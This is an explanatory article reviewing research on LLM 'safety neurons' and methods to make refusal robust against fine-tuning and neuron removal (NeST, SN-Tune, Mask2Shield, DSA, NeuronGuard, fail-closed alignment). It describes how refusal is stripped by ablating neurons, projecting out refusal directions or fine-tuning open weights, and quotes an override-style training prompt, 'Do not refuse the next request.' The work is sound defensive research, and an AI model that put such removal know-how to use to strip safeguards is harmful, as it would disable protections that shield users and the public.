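*Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (Zhao, Ke and Huang, 2026) presents SafeTuning, which also reinforces safety neurons. The method lowered attack success rates in several models and beat four other defences against jailbreaks.

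### Giving similar neurons one shared update

Behrouzi and colleagues' own method, NeST, trains far fewer numbers than SN-Tune and works only on feed-forward layers:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record how strongly each neuron's reading weights respond. Fit a linear classifier in each layer, and keep the neurons to which it gives unusually large positive weights.
2. Group the neurons that respond to the same prompts.
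3. Freeze the whole model and train one vector for each group.
4. Add that vector permanently to the reading weights of every neuron in the group.

For a neuron i in group c, the update is

new reading weights of i = old reading weights of i + v_c

where v_c is the vector that the group shares. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers long, a group costs 4,096 trainable numbers whether it has two neurons or two hundred. NeST trained about 0.4 million numbers per model on average, which at that width would be roughly 100 groups. The writing vectors stay as they were, so the training changes when a neuron is active but not what it adds.

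The training set had about 20,000 examples, half of them blunt harmful requests with refusals and half harmless reasoning questions with helpful answers. The test used jailbreaks, which the models had not seen in training. NeST lowered the average attack success rate of the ten models from 44.5% to 1.1%. Full fine-tuning on the same data reached 1.0% but trained 7.6 billion parameters on average. A rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, reached 7.6%. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the averages were 3.9% for NeST, 4.4% for LoRA and 3.2% for full fine-tuning. NeST clearly comes close to full fine-tuning, but its advantage over a small LoRA could depend mostly on the choice of judge.

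This is surprising because NeST selects neurons with a linear classifier, which can easily prefer a neuron for explosives over one for refusal. Perhaps the chosen neurons didn't already carry refusal, and NeST works because neurons that respond to harmful requests are a good place to attach it. Behrouzi and colleagues' ablations don't settle this, since they vary how many neurons are selected and how much those neurons share updates, but don't compare the selection with random neurons. NeST does seem to work better when it has more freedom to change the model. A looser cutoff, which admits more neurons, lowered the average attack success rate to 0.54%, and a stricter one raised it to 3.7%. Giving every neuron its own update lowered the rate to 0.3% but required training 5.3 million parameters.

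### Holding the neurons fixed while the model learns something else

Suppose a company downloads a chat model and fine-tunes it on its own documents. If the fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing the safety neurons, the company could try freezing those neurons during training.

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2026) gives a reason to think that this might take few neurons. According to the hypothesis, a model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing the request, along with some stock ways of refusing. A choice between two options shouldn't need much of the network.

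To find the units involved, they score each feed-forward neuron by

importance = variance of its activation × (length of its writing vector)²

and score the channels in attention similarly. A neuron whose activation never changes adds the same thing every time, so it can't help the model tell one request from another. Li and Kim compute the score once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary instructions. The difference between the two scores separates units that matter for safety from units that matter for usefulness, and units with a low total count as redundant. They set the cutoffs by pruning each group and checking what the model lost.

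| Kind of unit | What depends on it | Share in Llama2-7B-Chat | Share in Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critical | Refusal only | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Utility critical | Ordinary tasks only | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Complex | Both | about 71% | about 85% |
| Redundant | Neither | 14.8% | 6.6% |

When Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of general instructions and answers, about two thirds of the safety-critical units turned into complex ones, and some complex units came to serve only ordinary tasks. They thought this was why fine-tuning weakens refusal. To prevent it, they froze all the safety-critical units and the complex units that ranked highest for safety, together about 7.5% of the model, and trained the rest.

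The results below are for HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, as judged by a version of Llama Guard. Alpaca is another set of general instructions. The last column is the share of the damage that freezing prevented, calculated from Li and Kim's figures.

| Model | New training data | Before | After, nothing frozen | After, units frozen | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 39% |
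| Llama2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 44% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | 2.4% | 17.9% | 11.5% | 41% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 11% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 45.5% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 9% |

Freezing helped in every case, but it prevented less than half of the damage in Llama 2 and much less in Llama 3. Li says in NC State's press release, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, that freezing "allows the model to retain the safety characteristics of the original model", which is too strong even for Llama 2. Li and Kim acknowledge in the paper that the method works better on models that already have strong refusal, and Mistral was answering nearly half of the harmful requests before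 fine-tuning.

Freezing more units gave somewhat better results. With all the complex units frozen as well, which is about 72% of Llama 2, the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 7.9%. Freezing didn't hurt performance on the new task much. Li and Kim doubled the number of passes over the data so that the partly frozen models fitted it as well as the others, and scores on ten ordinary benchmarks were about the same with or without freezing.

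LoRA trains far fewer parameters than fine-tuning with the selected units frozen, yet it did more harm, which suggests that freezing doesn't help simply because less of the model changes. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-4 gave the worst possible harmfulness rating to 25.2% of Llama 2's answers with LoRA, 16.1% with full fine-tuning and 7.2% with the selected units frozen. The exact choice of units may matter less. When Li and Kim froze a similar number of neurons chosen by Zhao and colleagues' selector, the rate on HEx-PHI was 12.4%, compared with 12.1% for their own selector, although their own did better on a second set of harmful requests.

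### Why an earlier freezing experiment failed

Wei and colleagues had tried freezing in 2024 and concluded that it doesn't stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca and froze different shares of the weights, starting with those most important for safety. Attack success rates were as follows:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
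|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing made a real difference only with ten examples, and even then Wei and colleagues considered it effective only when more than half of the safety weights were frozen. With 100 examples, the rate was still 89% with two thirds of the weights frozen.

This looks like a flat contradiction, because Li and Kim used the same model and the same data source. But the experiments differ in several ways:

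| | Wei and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca examples | 10 to 100 | All 52,000 |
| What they froze | Single weights, up to 67% | Whole neurons and channels, about 7.5% |
| How they ranked it | Importance for safety | Importance for safety minus importance for usefulness |
| Attack success, nothing frozen | 53% to 94% | 5.3% |
| Attack success, with freezing | 23% to 94% | 3.0% |

The rates in this table are comparable because both papers took their requests from AdvBench and counted answers without a stock refusal phrase.

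Li and Kim emphasize the difference between freezing individual weights and freezing whole neurons. If only some of a neuron's weights are frozen, the others can still change, and the neuron can stop doing its job. Freezing the whole neuron prevents those changes. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because a neuron's activation also depends on its input. For example, a frozen refusal neuron with g · x = 2 and u · x = 1 has an activation of about 1.76. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers so that g · x drops to 0.5, the activation drops to about 0.31, and the neuron contributes less than a fifth of what it did, even though its weights haven't changed. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that refusal can weaken with every feed-forward weight unchanged. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can also build new pathways that bypass the old safety mechanism.

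I think the more important difference is how much damage fine-tuning did without any freezing. Li and Kim's fine-tuning on Alpaca left Llama 2 answering only 5.3% of the AdvBench requests, against 94% for Wei and colleagues. When Li and Kim did see heavy damage, their results were much closer to those of Wei and colleagues. Llama 3 failed to refuse 61.2% of these requests after fine-tuning on Dolly, and freezing the selected units reduced that only to 51.4%. Both papers are therefore consistent with freezing reducing mild damage but doing little against severe damage.

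It is unclear why 100 examples did so much more harm than 52,000. The learning rate, the number of passes or the prompt format could explain the difference. Guo and colleagues' rate of 85.7% after 100 harmless examples suggests that Wei and colleagues' result wasn't a fluke. To settle the matter, someone would have to freeze single weights and whole neurons under the same training recipe, at several levels of damage, and compare them with random sets of the same size.

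### Moving refusal away from the neurons that other tasks need

RSN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues' second method, is meant to provide some of the benefit of freezing without requiring the customer to freeze anything. They reason that fine-tuning on mathematics mostly changes the neurons that a model uses for all its work, which they call foundation neurons, so a safety neuron that is also a foundation neuron changes too. Before release, the developer therefore finds the foundation neurons by running Wikipedia text through the model, removes them from the list of safety neurons, and applies SN-Tune to the rest.

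Zhao and colleagues played the customer and trained two models on GSM8K. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Before GSM8K | After, no preparation | After, with SN-Tune first | After, with RSN-Tune first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

As the SN-Tune column shows, strengthening all the safety neurons made a model much safer at release, but one round of harmless fine-tuning removed nearly all of the benefit. RSN-Tune kept considerably more of it, with almost no loss of accuracy in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues say it couldn't bring the rate down to zero because too few safety neurons were left after the subtraction.

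Li and Kim suggest using the redundant units for this purpose. They identified the 20% of units that mattered least in the original Llama-7B base model and trained only those on Alpaca. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.2% to 13.4%, whereas ordinary full training lowered it to 8.8%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, training the redundant units gave 33.7% and full training gave 37.8%, so the results are more mixed than their claim of no loss in ability suggests. They also trained the model to follow instructions in general rather than to refuse. They argue that safety training is a simpler case of the same thing, which may well be true, but the experiment doesn't test it. If refusal sits in units that nothing else needs, anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also delete those units without losing any other ability.

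### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

The alternative is to repair the model after fine-tuning has damaged it. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this by transplanting weights from a safer copy of the model, without further training.

They first need the safer copy. They take the weights after imitation training, W₀, and after preference training, W_a, and continue past the second in the same direction:

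W_safer = W_a + β (W_a − W₀)

If a weight went from 0.2 to 0.3 during preference training and β is 1, the safer copy has 0.4. The method then selects the 20% of weights that matter most for refusing. These are called neurons in the paper, but they are single entries in the LoRA tables. The method compares the selected weights in the safer copy with those in the fine-tuned model, layer by layer, and copies the safer values into the fine-tuned model mainly in the layers where the two differ most.

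In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples of sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and replaced between 1% and 30% of the examples with harmful ones. The fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to 61.1% of harmful requests on average. The repair lowered this to 22.8% and left accuracy on film reviews unchanged at about 95%. How well the repair works depends on how the model learned to refuse. It lowered the rate from 56.6% to 20.4% for a model that had gone through DPO, but from 53.3% to just 46.6% for one with imitation training only. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to imitation training, which they say puts less safety into the neurons and so leaves less to restore.

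Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*, filter the weight changes made by fine-tuning. They subtract a base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the direction in which post-training moved them. They then keep mostly the part of the LoRA update that lies along this direction, but only for neurons that are important on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones. They select more neurons about a third of the way through the network, where the chat model begins to treat harmful and harmless prompts most differently from the base model.

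This repair lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 55% to 14% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but only from 58% to 45% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. These rates come from a keyword search on 100 prompts. GPT-4o also scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and the GSM8K model's average fell from 3.95 to 1.94 with the repair. The repaired model may often be giving answers that contain no refusal phrase but are not very harmful.

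The largest reported improvement is from NeST, which does require training. Behrouzi and colleagues took ten fine-tuned variants of the models they had already studied, including one for medical advice, one for finance and one for Korean. They reused the neuron groups from each original model and trained new shared vectors on safety data. The earlier fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 53.8%, and the new vectors lowered it to 0.8%, with no variant above 1.6%. This suggests that the groups remain useful after a model is specialized, so a developer could publish them once for everyone who adapts the model. The comparison covers only attack success, so it doesn't show whether the medical model is still as good at medicine.

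### What the extra refusal costs

Any of these methods could make a model refuse things it should answer. After NeST, the ten models refused an average of 0.9% of 500 harmless questions. This was an easy test, because the questions came from Natural Reasoning, which also supplied the harmless training examples, and few people would mistake a reasoning problem for a harmful request. Borderline prompts like the ones Meta collected for Llama 3 would be much harder.

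NeST's models also lost some ability. Average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, while GSM8K fell by less than one point. Behrouzi and colleagues note that these benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer, and take the fairly stable scores as a sign that the models don't refuse too much. But refusals could still account for some of the nearly five-point drop on ARC.

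The underlying problem, which Chen and colleagues ran into, is that refusal and helpfulness share neurons. In Llama 2, Li and Kim counted more than fifty units that serve both for every safety-critical one. Zhao and colleagues found with RSN-Tune that a developer who avoids the shared neurons has few left to work with.

Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for safety with the top 5% for ordinary tasks in each part of Llama2-7B-chat, and found less overlap in the feed-forward layers than in attention. This is a reason to work on feed-forward neurons, as NeST does, even if Zhao and colleagues are right that most safety neurons are in attention.

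### Who has to cooperate

With a downloaded model, freezing and repair only happen if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to do them. NC State's release describes a business that wants to adapt a model to its own field and keep it safe, and these methods are well worth using there. Someone who wants the model to answer harmful requests will leave them out, so they protect against accidental loss of refusal but not deliberate removal.

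A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can freeze or repair every model without needing the customer's agreement. Yi and colleagues' tests with up to 30% harmful examples suggest that this would help somewhat even against a customer who deliberately uploads such examples.

Strengthening the neurons before release doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, but there is little evidence that it withstands someone who has the weights. Behrouzi and colleagues designed NeST for models that users can reach only through prompts, and they say that a person with full access could alter the finished model regardless of how it learned to refuse. SN-Tune has a further problem, which is that it makes the model depend more on neurons it already relied on. In the original Llama2-7B-Chat, switching off about 0.5% of the neurons raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to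 87.2%, and strengthening those same neurons doesn't give the model others that could produce refusals if they were switched off.

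## Training the model to refuse without its main refusal neurons

Several methods from 2026 make the known safety neurons unavailable during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse using other neurons. The goal is distributed refusal, in which many neurons support refusing and no small set of them is essential.

### Why ordinary training doesn't create backups

Training changes a model most when it gets something wrong, and a model that already refuses has little to correct. Suppose that a model is about to answer a harmful request with either "I can't" or "Sure", and that its neurons add up to log-odds of 4 in favour of "I can't". The probability of a refusal is then 98.2%. The gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the log-odds has the size

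1 − probability of refusal

which is only 0.018 here. Now suppose that 3.5 of the 4 comes from a small group of safety neurons. With that group switched off, the log-odds drop to 0.5, the probability of refusal drops to 62%, and the gradient rises to 0.38, about 21 times its earlier size. The other neurons now get a strong training signal, which they didn't get while the main group was doing the work for them.

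Switching a neuron off also stops it from learning, because small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss while its activation stays at zero. After training, the developer switches the neurons back on, so the released model has its original safety neurons and, ideally, others that can produce a refusal without them.

### Freezing the safety neurons or switching them off

*SafeNeuron* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, February 2026) takes a milder approach. According to *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), SafeNeuron picks the neurons whose activations differ most between safe and unsafe inputs, freezes them, and trains the rest of the model with DPO. Because training can't change the frozen neurons, whatever the model learns about refusing has to go into other parameters.

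The weakness of freezing neurons is that they still contribute to the model's output during training, so the model in the example above would go on refusing with a probability of 98% throughout. DPO still changes the other neurons somewhat, because it rewards the model for preferring the refusal more strongly than it did at the start. But the model never has to refuse without the frozen neurons, so it may not learn to. This may be why the benefit of freezing varies so much. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reprints SafeNeuron's results for models whose safety neurons had been removed. Qwen2.5-14B answered 255 of 313 harmful requests after safety-focused DPO alone and 56 when the training also froze the neurons. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 22 and 20, so freezing made almost no difference.

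Ying and colleagues' own method, Mask2Shield, switches the neurons off. It works like this:

1. For each layer, fit one linear classifier to the values of g · x and another to the values of u · x, the two readings that each neuron multiplies together. Keep the readings with unusually large positive weights, more than three standard deviations above the average.
2. Take a harmful request and its refusal. Set the chosen readings to zero for the first 50 tokens of the answer, and compute the refusal loss.
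3. Take a harmless request, leave every neuron on, and measure how far the model's answer has moved from that of a frozen copy of the original model, the *teacher*.
4. Add the two losses and update all the weights.

A neuron's activation is the product of two readings, so setting either one to zero switches the neuron off. Ying and colleagues report the size of the list for three models, and it ranged from 2,548 to 3,926 entries. They train on only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and go through them four times, which usually takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

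A quarter of the harmful examples also include a random system prompt, an instruction that normally comes from whoever runs the model. One such prompt is "Do not refuse the next request." Including these prompts keeps the model from learning to refuse only under familiar instructions.

### Preventing a model that refuses everything

A model can get a perfect refusal loss by refusing every request, including requests for help with homework. The teacher in Mask2Shield is there to prevent this. For each token of a harmless answer, the method computes

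divergence = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Say the teacher gives the correct answer to a sum a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 10%. If the student, the model in training, moves to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. The full loss is

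loss = 5 × refusal loss with neurons off + 0.5 × divergence on harmless answers

When Ying and colleagues left out the divergence, the models still refused harmful requests very reliably, but they also began to refuse mathematics problems. Of each model's 100 answers to school mathematics questions, 73 contained a refusal phrase for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45 for Llama-3.2-3B and 27 for Qwen2.5-3B. None did when the divergence was included. Searching for phrases is a crude test, but "I'm sorry" is unlikely to appear in a mathematics answer that isn't a refusal.

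Mask2Shield trains the model on harmful requests only with neurons missing, and on harmless requests only with every neuron on. The model could therefore also learn the shortcut of refusing whenever those neurons are off, whatever the request. Someone who removed the neurons would then have a model that refuses everything. That failure would be safe, but it would make the method seem to have taught the model more about harmful requests than it really had.

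Distributed safety alignment (DSA), the method that Xie and colleagues built on their signed Taylor score, avoids this shortcut by switching off the same neurons on harmful and harmless examples. Its loss is

loss = refusal loss with neurons off + 0.5 × loss on harmless answers with neurons off

so the model also practises giving useful answers in its damaged state. After the removal of its safety neurons, a DSA-trained Qwen2.5-7B still answered every harmless test request.

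### Stopping refusal from gathering in a new small set

Suppose a single new neuron took over the whole function of the neurons that were off during training. The refusal loss would be low and the training would look successful, but anyone who found the new neuron could remove it.

DSA keeps the 8,000 neurons with the highest Taylor scores off throughout training. It also applies dropout to the rest, so each remaining neuron has a 15% chance of being off at each token. The method multiplies the activations of the neurons that stay on by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, to keep the average total activation the same.

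Xie and colleagues explain why dropout should spread refusal with a simplified model, in which each neuron j adds a contribution c_j to a refusal margin r, and the model refuses if r is positive. With a dropout probability of p, the average margin stays the same but its value varies from pass to pass:

variance of r = p / (1 − p) × Σ c_j²

A drop in the margin raises the refusal loss more than an equal increase lowers it, so this variation raises the average loss. Training can reduce the variation by making Σ c_j² smaller, which for a fixed total means spreading that total over more neurons.

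The same sum limits the damage from removing neurons. If someone removes any K of them, the margin stays positive as long as

r > √( K × Σ c_j² )

Here is what this gives for a margin of 10, assuming that it comes entirely from neurons with equal contributions:

| Where the margin of 10 comes from | Σ c_j² | Standard deviation with 15% dropout | Removals the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 neuron adding 10 | 100 | 4.2 | 0 |
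| 10 neurons adding 1 each | 10 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 100 neurons adding 0.1 each | 1 | 0.4 | 99 |

Dropout therefore pushes the model toward the bottom row, where refusal is hardest to remove. This simplified analysis assumes that removing one neuron doesn't change what the others contribute. In a real network, a neuron in layer 10 affects the input to neurons in layer 20, so the bound holds at best for small changes. Xie and colleagues describe it as a local explanation rather than a guarantee.

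The number of neurons kept off during training affects both how well the model's refusals survive neuron removal and how many harmless requests it answers. When Xie and colleagues switched off only 1,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B during training, the finished model answered none of the 313 harmful requests after their main removal test. It also answered only 32.5% of harmless requests. With 3,000 neurons off, it answered 92.5% of harmless requests, and with 8,000 it answered all of them but also answered 9 harmful ones. A developer who chose the setting by the removal test alone would have picked the 1,000-neuron version, which answers too few harmless requests to be of much use. That version wasn't reliably safe either, since it answered 168 of the 313 harmful requests when the neurons to remove were chosen in a different way.

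### Keeping the list of safety neurons current

Mask2Shield and DSA find the safety neurons once, before training. But if the training works, refusal moves to other neurons, and the model could come to depend on a new group that isn't on the original list.

Gao and colleagues designed NeuronGuard to follow refusal as it moves. The developer applies it while fine-tuning the model for an ordinary task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones:

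1. Every 200 steps, fit a linear classifier in each layer to 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, and list the 5% of neurons with the largest weights.
2. At every step, run some harmful requests with all neurons on and compute the refusal loss.
3. Run the same requests with the listed neurons off and compute the refusal loss again.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the outputs of the two runs.
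5. Add these three numbers to get the safety loss, compute the loss on the ordinary task, and update the weights using both.

The divergence compares two versions of the same model on harmful requests. It stops the version with neurons turned off from producing the right refusal words while its other predictions get much worse. The divergence in Mask2Shield has a different purpose.

To test the value of refreshing, Gao and colleagues replaced the refreshed list with a fixed one. After the removal of safety neurons, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.29 with the fixed list and 0.04 with the refreshed one. This isn't quite a clean comparison, because the fixed list came from SafeNeuron's selector instead of NeuronGuard's, so some of the difference could be due to the choice of neurons. A second experiment changed only the time between refreshes:

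| Steps between refreshes | Attack success rate | Accuracy on film reviews | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 88% | 44 minutes |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90% | 24 minutes |
| 200 | 0.04 | 93% | 14 minutes |
| 400 | 0.10 | 93% | 11 minutes |
| 800 | 0.26 | 93% | 10 minutes |

Refreshing the list every 800 steps gives a result close to that of the fixed list, even though both use NeuronGuard's own selector. Out-of-date lists therefore seem to be the main problem, at least for this method. Other methods may not need refreshing, since Mask2Shield and DSA both report low attack success rates with fixed lists, even when the safety neurons are identified again in the finished model for testing. DSA's dropout may partly substitute for refreshing, because it disrupts neurons whether or not they are on a list.

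### When safety and the ordinary task conflict

NeuronGuard trains for two goals at once, and the weight change that helps with film reviews is often bad for refusal. The two gradients then point in partly opposite directions. When this happens, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random, calls it g₁, and removes the part that opposes the other:

corrected g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a task gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. Adding them gives (2, 2), whose dot product with the safety gradient is zero, so this step would make no progress on safety. If NeuronGuard corrects the task gradient to (2, 2) before adding the safety gradient, the total is (1, 3). Its dot product with the safety gradient is 2, which is as much progress on safety as the safety gradient would make alone.

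This doesn't always let both goals make progress, though Gao and colleagues say it does. If NeuronGuard corrects the safety gradient instead, the total is (2.6, 2.2), and its dot product with the original safety gradient is −0.4, so the step makes safety slightly worse. Because NeuronGuard chooses at random which gradient to correct, safety gains 0.8 on average in this example, which is still better than the zero from simple addition.

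In the NeuronGuard experiments, without the correction, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 59%, not far above guessing, and the attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.80. Correcting both gradients at every conflict gave 66% accuracy and an attack success rate of 0.22. It's odd that simply adding the two losses did so much damage, since Mask2Shield and DSA add theirs and work well. The correction may be solving a problem specific to NeuronGuard's combination of losses and training data, so other methods may not need it.

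### How much of the benefit comes from switching neurons off

All three papers that switch neurons off also trained a version with every neuron left on. This is the most direct test of the idea, because it separates the effect of the missing neurons from that of some extra refusal training. These are attack success rates after the removal of safety neurons:

| Method and model | Original model | Trained with all neurons on | Full method |
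|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Shield, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81% | 70% | 0.6% |
| Mask2Shield, Qwen2.5-3B | 83% | 72% | 1.3% |
| Mask2Shield, Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 38% | 2.2% |
| NeuronGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 71% | 4% |
| DSA, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 7% to 12% | 2.9% |

Nearly all of Mask2Shield's benefit depends on switching neurons off. For DSA, ordinary training on the same data already gave most of the benefit. The range in DSA's row covers ordinary training and two versions with only one of DSA's disruptions, and all three were far below the original model's 89%.

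One possible reason is that DSA changes the weights much more. Its learning rate for this model is 20 times Mask2Shield's, and it uses 2,000 harmful prompts instead of 600. Enough ordinary refusal training may create some backups by itself, or move refusal away from the neurons that the test is designed to find. Checking this would require running both methods with the same data and learning rate.

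When Gao and colleagues removed the divergence between the two runs from NeuronGuard but kept the refusal loss with neurons off, the attack success rate was 0.78, slightly worse than the 0.71 from ordinary refusal training. So in their setup, training the model to refuse with neurons missing helped only when they also required the two runs to agree. Puzzlingly, Mask2Shield works without this requirement.

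The choice of neurons also matters. When Ying and colleagues switched off a random set of the same size during training, the attack success rates were 67%, 69% and 33% for the three models in the table, barely better than with all neurons on. Although the linear classifier is known to be weak at selecting neurons, switching off the ones it picked worked much better than switching off random ones. Part of the advantage could be that the removal test also picks neurons by comparing their activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so the model had already been trained with a similar set switched off.

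### Removing every refusal direction found so far

Two earlier methods, ReFAT and DeepRefusal, apply the same idea to the refusal direction by training a model to keep refusing while one refusal direction is missing from its activations. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that one direction isn't enough. A fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks, and they want refusal to work the same way.

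Their method has ten rounds. In each round, they search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, and add it to the directions from earlier rounds. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests with all of those directions removed at every layer and token. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, then each vector h in the residual stream becomes

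h − QQᵀh

For example, if h is (3, 4, 5) and the two directions found so far are the first two axes, removing them leaves (0, 0, 5). The model has to learn to refuse using only what is left.

On harmless prompts, the model keeps all its neurons, and a KL divergence term keeps its answers close to those of the original model, much as in Mask2Shield. Without this term, Gemma2-2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 94.5% when the term had its largest weight. The harmless prompts include 200 that look harmful but aren't, to keep the model from refusing whenever it sees certain words. The model learns from its own refusals, which gave much lower attack success rates than refusals written by another model, possibly because it didn't also have to learn a new style.

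The most informative experiment compares the full method with a version that removes only the newest direction in each round. Both produced ten directions in Llama3-8B. In both versions, five of the directions each reduced the model's compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added, so the model seemed to have several separate ways to refuse. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions, the attack success rate rose to 97% for the version that had removed only the newest direction, but to 1% for the full method. Mechanisms that look separate can therefore fail together, so a developer can't show that refusal has backups by counting the directions that trigger it.

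This is a concern for NeuronGuard because it switches the earlier neurons back on when it refreshes its list, so refusal could in principle return to them later. In this respect it resembles the weaker version of Coalson and Hong's method. Gao and colleagues don't test a list that only grows, which might eventually switch off too many neurons for the model to write a sentence. Ten lists of 5% could cover half of the neurons in every layer, whereas ten directions are a tiny part of a residual stream that is 4,096 numbers long.

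Fail-closed training doesn't make all ten directions equally good backups. In Llama3-8B, the last five were hardly active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model was by then refusing in a way that no single direction can describe, perhaps a nonlinear one. The training also helps protect against the removal of safety neurons, which did more damage to the trained models' ordinary abilities before refusal failed.

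### NeuronGuard's theorem

Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee that, under certain assumptions, NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate.

Say that a layer has s safety neurons, and that an attacker can exploit each of them with probability α, independently of the others. The theorem treats the attack as successful if at least one neuron is exploitable. For an undefended model, the probability of this is

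P_undefended = 1 − (1 − α)^s

Now suppose that the developer's list covers a share ρ of the safety neurons. According to the theorem, the attacker can use only the ones that the list missed:

P_defended = 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − ρ)s)

With 100 safety neurons and α = 0.05, the undefended probability is 1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994. If the list covers 80 of them, 20 are left, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

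There is also a price to pay, because a model with neurons off may behave differently from the normal model. Let η be a limit on the average KL divergence between their answers to harmful requests. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, implies that this difference can add at most √(2η) to the probability of an unsafe answer. Both bounds also include the same term for requests that the model was already close to answering, which cancels out when one compares them. The defended bound is therefore no higher than the undefended one if

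√(2η) ≤ P_undefended − P_defended

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.353, so η must be no more than about 0.062. This limit applies to the whole answer, and KL divergence adds up over tokens, so the limit for a 50-token refusal averages roughly 0.001 per token. Gao and colleagues say developers can estimate the coverage and the divergence from training logs, but they don't report values for either.

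The numbers in the example matter a great deal. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* puts safety neurons at about 5% of all neurons, which would be around 717 in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B instead of 100. Here is how the result changes:

| Safety neurons in the layer | α | Share covered | P_undefended | P_defended | Largest allowed η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.994 | 0.64 | 0.062 |
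| 100 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.994 | 0.92 | 0.0025 |
| 717 | 0.05 | 80% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.0000002 |
| 717 | 0.005 | 80% | 0.973 | 0.51 | 0.106 |

The condition is practically impossible to meet in the third row but fairly easy in the fourth, because each neuron there is only a tenth as likely to be exploitable. So the guarantee depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured.

### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

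Even if every assumption held, the theorem would compare two ceilings, and a lower ceiling doesn't imply a lower attack success rate. If η were 0.01, the defended ceiling in the first row would be at least 0.78, while the measured rate was 0.04. With α at 0.05, the ceiling could be that low only if the list missed less than one of the 100 neurons, so the theorem can't explain the experimental result.

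Independence is the least realistic assumption. Neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream, so a single change earlier in the network, such as Cao and colleagues' changes to attention, can weaken many of them together. If all 100 neurons always failed together, with a probability of 0.05, the attack would succeed 5% of the time whether the list covered 80 of them or none, so the guaranteed benefit would be zero.

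The formula also counts each safety neuron as another chance for an attack to succeed, which is the opposite of what distributed refusal is meant to do. Suppose the training works and raises the number of safety neurons in the layer from 100 to 1,000. Coverage of 80% leaves 200 of them uncovered, and the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.64 to more than 0.999. According to the theorem, the model becomes easier to attack as more neurons learn to refuse. If those neurons could replace each other, an attacker would have to disable many of them, and having more would help the developer.

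Another problem is that the theorem assumes the safety neurons on the list stay off in the released model, which would leave the attacker only the original safety neurons that the list missed. NeuronGuard switches neurons off only during training, so the attacker can target all 100 original neurons, as well as any that learned to refuse later.

Its definition of a safety neuron is also too broad. A neuron counts if its average activation is higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones by more than some threshold. In the toy model from earlier, that would include the topic neuron and even the compliance neuron. Covering 80% of such a list might mean covering very few neurons that produce refusals.

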